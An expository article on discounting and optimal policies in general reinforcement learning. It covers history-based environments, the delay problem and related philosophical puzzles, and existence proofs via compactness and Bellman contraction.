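# Discounting, horizons and the existence of optimal policies in general reinforcement learning

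## Agents, environments and the value of a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system, called an agent, can choose actions to collect as much reward as possible, where a reward is a number received after each action. Most of its theory assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its current situation. General reinforcement learning drops that assumption and allows what happens next to depend on everything that has happened so far. It often drops the fixed end date as well. An agent that acts forever receives infinitely many rewards, so comparing two ways of acting requires turning each infinite stream of rewards into a single number. This is usually done by discounting, which gives each reward a weight and leaves little total weight for the distant future. Even with discounting, depending on the rewards, the weights and the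 environment, the number may not exist, there may be no best way of acting, or the agent may later abandon the plan it originally ranked first.

### The interaction loop

At each step k, the agent picks an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward r_k. The *history* is the finite sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history, including histories that the policy would never bring about. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward for every history and action. Marcus Hutter's theory of general agents, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), builds on this interaction. The definitions here follow Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Leike calls the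 model dualistic because the agent is outside the environment and affects it only through actions. This separation fits a chess program but fits a robot less well, because the computer that selects the robot's actions is part of the world in which the robot moves.

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives a small example. Every evening a diner eats either pizza or Chinese food. She prefers pizza but dislikes having the same food twice in a row. On the first evening, pizza gives a reward of 1.0 and Chinese food gives 0.8. If she had pizza the evening before, pizza gives 0.7 and Chinese food gives 0.8. If she had Chinese food, pizza gives 1.0 and Chinese food gives 0.5. The diner observes only her reward, and the environment is deterministic.

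The policy can still introduce chance. Suppose the diner chooses by tossing a fair coin each evening. The probability of a history is then the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows them, so "pizza, then Chinese" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If one pizza in ten were burnt, the history in which she orders pizza, gets a good one and then orders Chinese would have probability 1/2 × 9/10 × 1/2 = 0.225. These probabilities determine the expected reward at every step. With no burnt pizzas, her expected reward is 0.9 on the first evening and 0.75 on each later one, the mean of 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5.

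### Histories and Markov states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment whose next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The diner's problem becomes an MDP if the state records her last meal, which requires only three states (none yet, pizza and Chinese).

If pizza instead gives a reward of 1/(n+1) once she has eaten n pizzas in her life, so that she tires of it for good, her last meal no longer determines the reward. No finite set of states is enough, because n has no upper limit. The history-based definition still covers this case, since the history contains every pizza. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) gives a less artificial example from chess, where two winning positions may earn different rewards because the player reached them by different strategies. The same paper calls history-based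 environments arguably the most general class.

Formally, though, every environment is an MDP if we take the whole history as the state. When the agent takes action a in state h, the probability of the next observation and reward depends only on h and a, and the new state is h with the latest action, observation and reward appended, so the Markov condition holds trivially. Hutter treats histories this way when he defines AIXI, his theoretical agent for unknown environments. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) uses a milder version of this construction for processes whose rules change with time. It pairs each state with the time step, so the rules for the pairs stay fixed.

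When the full history is the state, each state is one step longer than the one before it, so no state ever recurs. An agent therefore can't learn what pizza does in a given state by counting what happened on earlier visits. There are also far more states. After thirty evenings there are 2^30 possible sequences of dinners, more than a billion, whereas using only the last meal gave three states. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, describes the full history as a summary that is "always sufficient but not very useful", and lists problems in which a much shorter one is enough. Against a chess opponent with a fixed strategy, the current board is enough. In classical physics, the positions of objects at two successive moments are enough, and in repeated trials with unknown odds, the counts of past outcomes are enough.

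### The discounted value

Let γ_1, γ_2, γ_3 and so on be non-negative weights, one for each time at which a reward can arrive. Write Γ_k for the weight that remains from step k on, that is, γ_k + γ_{k+1} + γ_{k+2} + … The weights are *summable* if this total is finite. The discounted value of a reward stream from step k on is

V_k = (1/Γ_k) Σ γ_i r_i, with the sum running over i = k, k+1, k+2, …

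This is the definition in Hutter (2006), *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. In the stochastic case, the value of a policy after a given history is the expectation of V_k under that policy, given the history.

Bounded rewards and summable weights make the sum converge. If no reward exceeds B in absolute value, then

Σ |γ_i r_i| ≤ B Σ γ_i = B Γ_k < ∞,

so the series converges absolutely, and division by Γ_k leaves a number between −B and B.

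The bound holds for every possible reward stream, so it also holds for the expectation, whatever the environment. The literature usually takes rewards between 0 and 1, which puts values between 0 and 1 as well. This loses little generality, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, provided the environment's probabilities sum to one at every step.

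In the diner example, we can use the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so Γ_1 = 1. If she always eats pizza, the first evening contributes 1/2 × 1.0 and all later evenings together contribute 1/2 × 0.7, so the policy's value is 0.85. The values of the other policies can be calculated in the same way.

| Policy | Expected rewards, first four evenings | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
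| Alternate, pizza first | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 | 14/15 ≈ 0.933 |
| Alternate, Chinese first | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 13/15 ≈ 0.867 |
| Always pizza | 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.850 |
| Toss a coin | 0.9, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.825 |
| Always Chinese | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.650 |

Why divide by Γ_k? By the eleventh evening the remaining weight is 1/1024. Without the division every policy's value would have shrunk to about a thousandth, although the dinners are as good as ever. The division puts values at different times on one scale, and it can't change which policy ranks first at step k, because Γ_k is the same for all of them. (If the weights stop altogether after some date, Γ_k becomes zero and the formula breaks down. Leike then sets the value to zero.)

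With γ_i = 1/(i(i+1)), one of Hutter's examples, Γ_k is exactly 1/k, and alternating with pizza first is worth about 0.939 at the start, compared with 0.933 under the previous weights. The difference between the weights is larger further out. On the eleventh evening, 1/11 of the original weight remains, compared with 1/1024 under the previous weights. How fast Γ_k falls determines the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter.

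### Where the formula comes from

Discounting of this kind entered economics with Paul Samuelson's discounted utility model of 1937. In Lattimore and Hutter's notation, Samuelson valued a stream of consumption from time k on as

V_k = Σ d_{t−k} r_t, with the sum running over t = k, k+1, k+2, …

Here r_t is the well-being felt at time t, and its weight depends only on the delay t − k. Lattimore and Hutter list the model's restrictions. Two lives with the same weighted sum count as equally good, even if one is calm and the other full of ups and downs. The weights can't change as the person ages. And in the simple versions that economists commonly use, the enjoyment of a meal doesn't depend on earlier meals, so someone who prefers pizza today must prefer it every day. The diner example removes this last restriction by letting rewards depend on history, so the diner can get sick of pizza.

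Samuelson's weights depend on the delay before a reward, whereas the weights γ_i depend on its date. The two are equivalent for geometric weights, where γ_i = γ^i for some number γ below one, because γ^t = γ^k · γ^(t−k) and the normalisation cancels the constant factor γ^k. For any other weights, the two differ. Lattimore and Hutter cover both by allowing the agent a different set of weights at every step.

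The method of calculation comes from dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Its central idea is to split a value into the next reward and the value of everything after it. Write P for the diner's best value after a pizza and C for her best value after Chinese. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on,

P = the larger of ½(0.7) + ½P and ½(0.8) + ½C,

C = the larger of ½(1.0) + ½P and ½(0.5) + ½C.

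The first option in each line is pizza and the second is Chinese. The solution is P = 13/15 and C = 14/15, and after either meal the better choice is the other one. On the first evening, pizza gives ½(1.0) + ½P = 14/15 and Chinese gives ½(0.8) + ½C = 13/15. So no policy can do better than the one in the top row of the table.

Two unknowns are enough here because the diner keeps returning to the same two states. When whole histories are the states, the equations have the same form, but no state ever recurs. The value after "pizza" depends on the value after "pizza, Chinese", which depends on the value after "pizza, Chinese, pizza", and so on. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that such equations are therefore not self-consistency conditions that can be solved as a closed system. He also proves that if a map from histories to states yields an MDP with fixed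 rules, that MDP has the same optimal values and optimal policies as the original problem.

Hutter has never claimed that the underlying decision theory is new. His 2003 text describes its account of agents in known environments as the essence of sequential decision theory in a new presentation. That text also gives the agent a finite lifetime, mainly because the limit as the lifetime goes to infinity might not exist. General summable weights, which Hutter traces to his 2002 work, made the infinite case manageable. The framework is still in use. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines returns with geometric weights and the factor 1 − γ in front, which is the normalised formula again.

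### Defined, attained, kept to

Three questions about an agent's value are easy to confuse: whether the value is defined, whether some policy attains the best value, and whether the agent will keep to its plan. For bounded rewards and summable weights, the two-line argument above shows that the value is defined for every policy in every environment. It does not follow that some policy attains the best value. Even if a best policy exists at every step, the one that is best by the standards of step 5 may differ from the one that was best by the standards of step 1. This may happen when weights are attached to delays. Weights attached to dates prevent it, as Leike notes, because a reward due at step i carries the weight γ_i whenever the agent considers it.

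The second question depends on the difference between a maximum and a supremum. A maximum is the largest member of a set. A supremum, or least upper bound, is the smallest number that no member exceeds, and it need not belong to the set. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on have no largest member, but their supremum is 1. If those were the values of the available policies, the optimal value would be 1 and no policy would attain it. Leike, like Kim and Lee, therefore defines the optimal value as a supremum over policies and an optimal policy as one that attains it. Hutter uses a maximum, but he assumes a geometric discount and finitely many actions, observations and rewards. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists under those conditions.

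Even when no optimal policy exists, there may be policies that are nearly optimal. For ε > 0, a policy is *ε-optimal* if its value is within ε of the supremum. If the supremum of the values at the start is finite, then for every ε > 0 some policy is ε-optimal at the start, because otherwise the supremum minus ε would be a smaller upper bound.

A policy that is close to optimal at the start can be far from optimal later. Suppose the diner alternates for ten evenings, pizza first, and then eats Chinese forever. Seen from the first evening, the lapse lowers the value of her policy by less than 0.0005, since only 1/1024 of the discount weight is left when it begins. On the eleventh evening, however, her policy is worth 0.5, and the best available is worth 14/15. Leike's definition therefore requires a policy to be within ε of the optimal value after every history, not only at the start. By contrast,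 a policy that attains exactly the optimal value at the start also acts optimally after every history it can reach.

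## When waiting always pays more, no best policy exists

The delay problem is a small environment in which no policy attains the best value. At each step, the agent either waits, which gives no reward, or stops. Stopping at once gives a reward of 1/2, stopping after one wait gives 2/3, and in general stopping after n waits gives (n+1)/(n+2). All later rewards are zero. An agent that never stops gets no reward.

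Without discounting, a policy's value is its expected total reward. Every payment is below 1, but the payments get arbitrarily close to 1, so the supremum of the values is 1 and no policy attains it. Choosing the stopping time at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

The agent can get arbitrarily close to the supremum. Stopping after n waits falls short by 1/(n+2), which is at most ε once n is at least 1/ε − 2, so getting within 0.01 takes 98 waits. This agent can also stay close to optimal throughout, unlike the diner who alternates for ten evenings and then lapses. While it waits, the planned payment is still ahead and the supremum is still 1. If it has waited longer than planned, it can stop and collect more than it planned to.

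If an agent lives for m steps, its best plan is to wait m − 1 times and stop at the last step, for a payment of m/(m+1). With lifetimes of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, the agent waits 9, 99 and 999 times. As m grows, these plans converge to a policy that waits at every step, because at any given step, every agent with a long enough lifetime waits. An immortal agent that follows this limit policy never stops and earns zero.

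Hutter uses almost the same example in his comparison of discounted and average reward, and remarks that immortal agents are lazy. He attributes the problem to undiscounted sums, which count early and late rewards equally. This may be acceptable over a finite lifetime but can be catastrophic over an infinite one.

The example reappears in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than collecting rewards. The agent has two actions and receives 1 − 1/t if it first takes action 1 at step t. It should take action 1 at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter present this as a warning that a well-defined goal may have no optimal policy.

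### Where the limit goes wrong

The policies "stop after n waits" converge to "never stop", in the sense that at any given step, every policy with large enough n waits. Their values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which converge to 1, but the value of "never stop" is 0. This drop at the limit can't be predicted from the finite-lifetime plans, because each of them does better than the one before.

Wyeth and Hutter describe the fault as a failure of continuity. A way of valuing histories is continuous if a long enough beginning of any infinite history determines its value to within whatever margin we choose. Continuity guarantees a best policy when combined with compactness, a property of the space of histories. The delay problem lacks continuity because after a million waits the total can still be 0 or above 0.999999. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by allowing undiscounted sums only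 if the expected reward still to come shrinks to zero over time, uniformly over all policies. The delay problem fails this condition because an agent that has waited a million times can still get nearly 1.

The jump also breaks Bellman's method, which worked for the diner. Until the agent stops, the optimal value is 1, however long it has waited. Waiting therefore always has an optimal value of 1, while stopping pays less, so an agent that always picks the action with the higher optimal value waits forever. No single step is an identifiable mistake, because waiting one more step never lowers the supremum of what the agent can still get.

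The equations themselves have become uninformative too. If V_n is the best value after n waits, then

V_n = the larger of (n+1)/(n+2) and V_{n+1}.

Setting every V_n to 1 solves this, but so does setting every V_n to 2 or 17. The diner's equations had a single solution because each of them multiplied the future value by 1/2. Without a discount, each V_n can equal the next one even if the agent never receives that much reward.

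### How long a discounting agent waits

Now give the agent a geometric discount γ between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant factor that is the same for every policy, stopping after n waits is worth

v_n = γ^n (n+1)/(n+2).

Waiting once more multiplies this by

v_{n+1}/v_n = γ (n+2)² / ((n+1)(n+3)) = γ (n+2)² / ((n+2)² − 1).

Another wait is worthwhile exactly when this ratio is above 1, which rearranges to (n+2)² < 1/(1−γ). The left side grows with n, so the values rise at first and then keep falling. The best wait is therefore the smallest n for which (n+2)² is at least 1/(1−γ). If the two sides are equal, n and n+1 are equally good.

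| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Best number of waits | Payment received | Discounted value v_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.686 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8 or 9 | 0.900 or 0.909 | 0.830 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.969 | 0.940 |

With γ = 0.95, for instance, two waits are worth 0.677, three are worth 0.686 and four are worth 0.679. If γ is below 3/4, the agent stops at once. The best number of waits grows slowly as γ approaches 1, because doubling n+2 requires cutting 1−γ to about a quarter of its value.

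Discounting works here because it removes the jump. As n grows, γ^n shrinks to zero, so the values of the policies "stop after n waits" converge to 0, the value of "never stop". Lattimore and Hutter use this environment to contrast the geometric agent, which stops after finitely many steps, with a planner that looks only two steps ahead. That planner never stops either, but for a different reason. It has a best plan at every step but keeps abandoning it.

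Whether the discount solves the original problem depends on why it is there. If it reflects a real disadvantage of delay, such as the chance that the agent breaks down before it collects its reward, then taking 0.8 after three waits is the right answer. If the discount is only a device to make a maximum exist, then whoever picks γ has in effect picked the stopping time. As γ goes to 1, the best wait grows without limit and the limit policy is again never to stop, so taking the limit doesn't avoid the choice. Hutter notes that limit policies of this kind can perform very poorly, so γ has to be fixed in advance, and he asks how to choose it.

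### Ever-better wine and Satan's apple

Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty, mostly without discounting. In 1983 John Pollock asked in *Noûs* when one should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. (Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle.) Whatever day we choose, the next day would be better, and never opening the bottle wastes it. If there is a limit to how good the wine can get, this is the delay problem. If there is no limit, the values have no finite supremum, so "within ε of the best" is undefined.

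In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) mention Pollock's wine as a relative of their own puzzle, "Trumped". In that puzzle, a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. At the end of that day he gets the same offer again. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so stopping after n deals leaves him n days better off overall. He therefore takes every deal and spends eternity in Hell. They say he makes the ordinary mistake of evaluating each deal on its own, without asking which later deals he will accept.

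They then construct a puzzle in which nobody makes that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. If she takes only finitely many of the pieces other than piece 1, then taking piece 1 as well gets her more apple and she still keeps her place. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. So taking piece 1 is better whatever else she does. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

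This is a harder case than the delay problem. In the delay problem, waiting is better than stopping now only if the agent will stop later, so an agent that was sure it would otherwise wait forever should stop immediately. But Eve's reason for taking a piece doesn't depend on what she does with the other pieces.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's inference for the case where Eve must decide on all the pieces at once. Suppose that your green trousers go better than any others with whatever else you might wear. If you have finitely many outfits, one of them is best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise swapping them in would improve it. That argument requires a best outfit, but Eve has no best selection, since one more piece improves any finite one. So even though each piece is worth taking whatever she does with the others, she isn't obliged to take any particular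 piece. She therefore doesn't have to take them all, but this leaves open how many she should take.

### What to do when there is no best option

One answer is to settle for something good enough, as Arntzenius and colleagues suggest for cases with a ceiling. If God offers you any finite lifespan you name, and the benefit of extra years levels off, you should name a very large number. In the delay problem, this means choosing an ε and waiting at least 1/ε − 2 times. But nothing determines ε. An agent content with 0.99 could have had 0.999 by waiting another 900 steps, without penalty. *We Are Optimizers* objects more generally to the philosopher Michael Slote's defence of settling for less than the best. It argues that lowering the benchmark for rationality gains only a label with little normative value. It finds settling more plausible when searching for the best option is itself a burden,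 but waiting in the undiscounted delay problem has no such drawback.

Still, this complaint seems weaker here than usual, because the delay problem has no best option to pass up. Any agent that ever collects a payment must accept less than it could have had. Settling has a more serious weakness when payoffs have no upper bound. Arntzenius and colleagues concede that "pick a large number" then gives no guidance, except relative to some arbitrary threshold.

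Another answer is that the agent should bind itself in advance. Eve could commit irrevocably to taking the first million pieces and no more. Merely intending to stop there isn't enough if she decides piece by piece, because piece 1,000,001 will look as good as the others did. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve can't bind herself and is sure that none of her choices affects her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding on one piece and each caring only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The other advisers reason the same way, so Eve takes every piece and is thrown out. On this view, her reasoning is not at fault, and she suffers because she can't bind herself.

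Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to the principle behind this defence, which is that disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only when agents can't bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests that we reject it. If he is right, Eve's result counts against the rule that requires her to take every piece.

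Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of binding. It prevents the disaster but does not select a plan, since committing to a million pieces is worse than committing to a million and one. Eve's binding must also be very reliable. In a footnote, they credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that if she has even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, she is certain to take infinitely many.

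Doing well is much easier in the delay problem. An agent that stops with probability 1/100 at every step is certain to stop eventually, and its expected payment is about 0.963. It doesn't have to commit to a date or count steps. But it still has to choose the probability, and a smaller positive one would always be better.

The remaining answer is to deny that rationality always permits some act. If acting rationally means choosing an option that no other option beats, then every stopping time in the delay problem is irrational, and so is never stopping. Arntzenius and colleagues partly agree. They hold that when no option is best, the question "What should I do?" has no unambiguous answer, and that when the options' value has no upper bound either, we should settle for ranking them as more or less rational. In the delay problem, this ranking rules out never stopping, which comes last, below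 stopping at once.

A ranking doesn't determine when the agent should stop, and an agent that keeps moving up the ranking one step at a time will wait forever. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that it is puzzling what would cause someone to pick one lifespan over another, but reply that we already accept something similar with Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will go to one rather than starve. The comparison is limited, because the ass loses nothing by taking either bale, whereas an agent that stops after n waits has chosen something strictly worse than stopping after n+1.

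## Why bounded rewards and a summable discount guarantee a best policy

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if rewards are bounded, the discount is summable, and there are finitely many actions and observations, then an optimal policy always exists, however strongly the environment depends on the past. These conditions rule out what happens in the undiscounted delay problem, where better and better policies converge to one that earns nothing.

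### The theorem and its assumptions

One of the theorem's two main assumptions is that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A further assumption, made for convenience, is that the history and the latest action together determine the next reward, so chance enters only through the observations.

The other, Assumption 9 in their numbering, limits what is at stake in the distant future. Let σ_t be the most that any policy can expect to collect from step t on, as seen from the start:

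σ_t = sup over policies π of E_π[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …].

Assumption 9 requires σ_t to shrink to zero as t grows. The rewards keep their original weights here, because dividing by Γ_t would obscure how little late rewards contribute to the value at the start.

If the discount weights are summable, Assumption 9 holds in every environment. No reward exceeds 1, so σ_t is at most Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …. This is the tail of a convergent sum, so it shrinks to zero as t grows. The undiscounted delay problem violates the assumption because σ_t equals 1 for every t.

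The supremum over policies is essential. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gave an earlier version of the theorem that required only that each policy's own remaining reward shrink to zero. The undiscounted delay problem meets that condition, because a policy that stops after n waits has nothing left to collect from step n+2 on, and a policy that never stops never collects anything. But the problem has no optimal policy, so the 2011 condition is too weak. The later version requires, for every ε, a single step after which no policy has more than ε left to collect.

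Lattimore and Hutter describe this restriction as necessary to guarantee an optimal policy, but some environments without it still have one. For example, if stopping yielded 1/2 however long the agent had waited, σ_t would stay at 1/2 forever, but stopping at once would be optimal.

### The proof by compactness

The proof treats deterministic policies as points in a space and shows that the value can't jump as we move through it.

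The distance between two policies is e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they choose different actions after some history, or 0 if they never differ. "Stop after n waits" and "never stop" first differ at step n+1, so their distance is e^(−(n+1)), which goes to zero as n grows. This makes precise the earlier claim that the stopping policies converge to never stopping.

We next show that this space is *compact*, which means that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. There are finitely many actions at step 1, so infinitely many policies in the sequence choose the same one. These form the first group. Only finitely many histories can precede step 2, so there are finitely many ways of acting at step 2, and infinitely many policies in the first group agree there too. These form the second group, and repeating the argument gives a group for every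 later step. To build the subsequence, we pick one policy from the first group, a later one from the second group, and so on. From the t-th pick onwards, all the picks act alike for the first t steps, so they converge to the policy that acts, at each step, as all but finitely many of them do.

The argument only needs the number of possibilities at each stage to be finite, but that number is usually enormous. Over ten evenings, the diner who chooses between pizza and Chinese food could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 histories. With two choices at each, she has 2^1023 deterministic policies, or about 10^308. So the proof shows that a best policy exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

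Continuity follows from Assumption 9. If two policies agree before step t, they produce the same histories with the same probabilities until then, so their expected rewards can differ only from step t on. Each policy collects between 0 and σ_t from that step on, so their values differ by at most σ_t. For the diner with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, two policies that agree for ten evenings differ in value by at most 1/1024. With the weights 1/(i(i+1)), the bound is 1/11. In both cases, we can make the difference as small as we like by requiring the policies to agree for long enough.

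By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so an optimal policy exists. The argument starts with a sequence of policies whose values converge to the supremum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy π*. By continuity, the values along that subsequence converge to the value of π*. Those values also converge to the supremum, so π* attains it. In the undiscounted delay problem, this argument fails only because the value function is not continuous.

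The compactness of the policy space does not depend on what the agent maximises, so Lattimore and Hutter use it again to prove that an equilibrium exists for agents whose preferences change over time.

Allowing randomised policies would not raise the maximum value. Suppose the agent draws an action for every possible history before the first step, then follows the resulting deterministic policy. The environment responds only to the actions the agent takes, so every history has the same probability as if the agent had drawn its actions along the way. The value of a randomised policy is therefore an average of the values of deterministic policies and can't exceed the largest of them.

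### The proof by Bellman's equation

An older proof works with values instead of policies. In *On Continuous Dynamic Programming with Discrete Time-Parameter*, Schäl (1972) credits the rigorous foundations of this approach to R. E. Strauch and to David Blackwell, whose paper on discounted dynamic programming appeared in 1965. In *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, Light (2023) gives a short modern version for geometric discounting.

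Let f be any bounded guess at the best value in each state. The Bellman operator T turns f into a new guess by looking one step ahead:

(Tf)(s) = max over actions a of [(1−γ) r(s,a) + γ E f(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The factor 1−γ keeps values on the normalised scale. Suppose two guesses differ by at most δ in every state. For any action, the reward term is the same for both, and the future terms differ by at most γδ. Taking the best action can't widen that gap, so the new guesses also differ by at most γδ.

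A contraction is an operator that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below one. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a complete space, such as the space of bounded guesses, has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess. In the diner's equations, where γ is 1/2, the fixed point is P = 13/15, the best value after a pizza, and C = 14/15, the best value after Chinese food.

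| Applications of T | Guess for P | Guess for C | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.933 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.825 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.875 | 0.058 |

Each application of the operator halves the largest error. But in the undiscounted delay problem, the operator leaves the guesses 2 and 17 unchanged, which is why the equations there had so many solutions.

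We still have to show that the fixed point, x, is the optimal value. The constant guess 1 is an upper bound on the value of every policy. The operator picks the best action for one step and then adds the discounted guess, so it turns one upper bound into another. Applying it repeatedly therefore gives upper bounds that converge to x, so no policy is worth more than x.

The other direction uses the policy that always picks an action attaining the maximum in the equation for x. Following this policy for n steps and then receiving x is worth exactly x. What comes after n steps has weight γ^n, which goes to zero, so the policy's own rewards must be worth x, and the policy is therefore optimal. The same rule fails in the undiscounted delay problem because the weight on the future never shrinks.

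Blackwell's theory is stated in terms of states, but whole histories can serve as states. A rule that assigns an action to each state is then an ordinary history-based policy. The proof gives a policy that is optimal after every history, including histories that would never occur under that policy.

### What each proof needs

The contraction proof requires a single factor below one that works in every state. When weights depend on dates, the factor at step k is Γ_{k+1}/Γ_k. For geometric weights this is always γ. For the weights 1/(i(i+1)) it is k/(k+1), which gets arbitrarily close to 1, so the proof doesn't apply as it stands. The compactness proof requires only that σ_t shrink to zero, so it covers these weights as well as undiscounted problems in which the achievable rewards shrink to zero fast enough.

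In return, the contraction proof gives a way to approximate the optimal value with a known error. It also allows infinitely many actions, as long as some action attains the maximum each time.

The last part of the Bellman proof works without a fixed contraction factor, since it only requires the remaining reward to shrink to zero. Schäl uses this in his existence theorem, where the discount factor may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. He assumes that the expected total of positive rewards from step n on, under the plan that maximizes it, is finite and shrinks to zero as n grows. This condition is very close to Assumption 9 but predates it by about forty years. If we take histories as states and remove those that no policy can reach, the assumptions of Lattimore and Hutter satisfy all of Schäl's conditions, so their existence theorem follows from his. Their proof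 is still useful because it is much shorter and avoids the technicalities that Schäl needs for continuous states.

### Infinitely many actions or observations

Suppose the agent can choose any action n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n at the first step. All later rewards are zero. The supremum of the rewards is 1, and no action attains it. Discounting doesn't change this, because all the reward comes at the first step.

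Here the value is continuous but the policy space isn't compact. Any two policies that start with different actions are e^(−1) apart, so an infinite sequence of policies with distinct first actions has no convergent subsequence. In the undiscounted delay problem, by contrast, the policy space is compact but the value is discontinuous.

Near-optimal policies still exist. With a geometric discount, the agent can choose, after every history, an action whose value is within (1−γ)ε of the best. The total loss is then at most

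(1−γ)ε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε.

This is how Light constructs an ε-optimal policy. Lattimore and Hutter expect some of their theorems to hold for infinite action sets if we allow an error of ε. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, Harrison (1972) found ε-optimal policies for countably many states and actions with unbounded rewards that satisfy certain weaker conditions.

To get an exact optimum back, we can try adding a limit action, ∞, to which the numbered actions converge. The action set is now compact, but whether a best action exists depends on the reward for ∞. If that reward is at least 1, ∞ is a best action, but if it is 0, there is still no best action. A function that may jump up at a limit but never down is called *upper semicontinuous*. Such a function attains its maximum on every compact set, so full continuity is not needed.

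Having infinitely many possible observations does not rule out an optimal policy in the way that having infinitely many actions can. Suppose the agent first observes a positive integer N, with probability 2^(−N), and then presses one of two buttons. It has infinitely many situations to plan for, but only two buttons to compare in each. It can choose the better button for each N, and the resulting policy is optimal.

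The compactness proof needs a small change here. For each m, consider the policy that presses the left button only if N = m. These policies all first differ at step 2, so they are at distance e^(−2) from each other and no subsequence converges. If observations are countable, we can fix this by listing all finite histories and basing the distance on how far down the list two policies agree. The policy space is compact under this distance, by the same selection argument applied to one history at a time. The value is still continuous because, for any given policy, a finite part of the list covers nearly all the probability up to the point where the remaining rewards are negligible.

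### Continuous states and actions

If a robot arm can move to any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, inclusive, its set of actions is infinite but compact. Results for such cases also require rewards and the effects of actions to vary smoothly enough.

One set of conditions requires only upper semicontinuity of the reward, but in the state and the action jointly. Schäl attributes results of this kind to A. Maitra, who published them in the late 1960s. In Light's version, an optimal policy exists under three conditions. First, the reward is bounded and upper semicontinuous. Second, the available actions in each state form a compact set, which may shrink suddenly as the state changes but may not suddenly grow. More exactly, any open set that contains a state's available actions also contains those of all nearby states. Third, the transition probabilities are continuous, meaning that the expected value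 of any bounded continuous function of the next state changes continuously with the current state and action.

Schäl requires continuity only in the action, not in the state, again with compact action sets. But he needs a stronger form of continuity for the transitions. As two actions get closer, the probabilities they give to any set of next states must also get closer, uniformly over all sets. An arm that moves exactly to the chosen angle does not satisfy this condition. The commands "30 degrees" and "30.001 degrees" always lead to different positions, so the set containing only the first position has probability 1 under one command and 0 under the other. Conditions like Maitra's do allow this arm. If motor noise spreads the final position smoothly around the target, Schäl's condition also holds, and the reward may then jump from one position to the next.

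Continuous states bring another difficulty even if every state has a best action, because choosing one separately in each state may not give a *measurable* policy. We need the policy to be measurable to calculate an expected reward. Roughly, this means that the set of states in which it picks any given range of actions has a well-defined probability. The usual requirement uses Borel sets, which we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

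Light reproduces an example of Blackwell's. The state s and the action a are numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 if the point (s, a) lies in a certain Borel set B in the unit square and 0 otherwise. Let E be the set of states in which some action earns the reward. One can choose B so that E is not a Borel set. Every state has a best action, since some action earns the reward in E and every action earns 0 outside it. But no Borel policy earns the reward in every state of E, because the states in which a Borel policy earns it form a Borel set, and E is not one. For the same reason, no Borel policy comes within 1/2 of the best value in every state.

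The standard remedy is to allow more policies. Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, use universally measurable sets. For every probability distribution, such a set differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero, so its probability is always well defined. E is universally measurable but not Borel. Their selection theorem gives a universally measurable rule that is within ε of the best value in every state. The rule attains the best value wherever some action does, so in Blackwell's example it wins throughout E.

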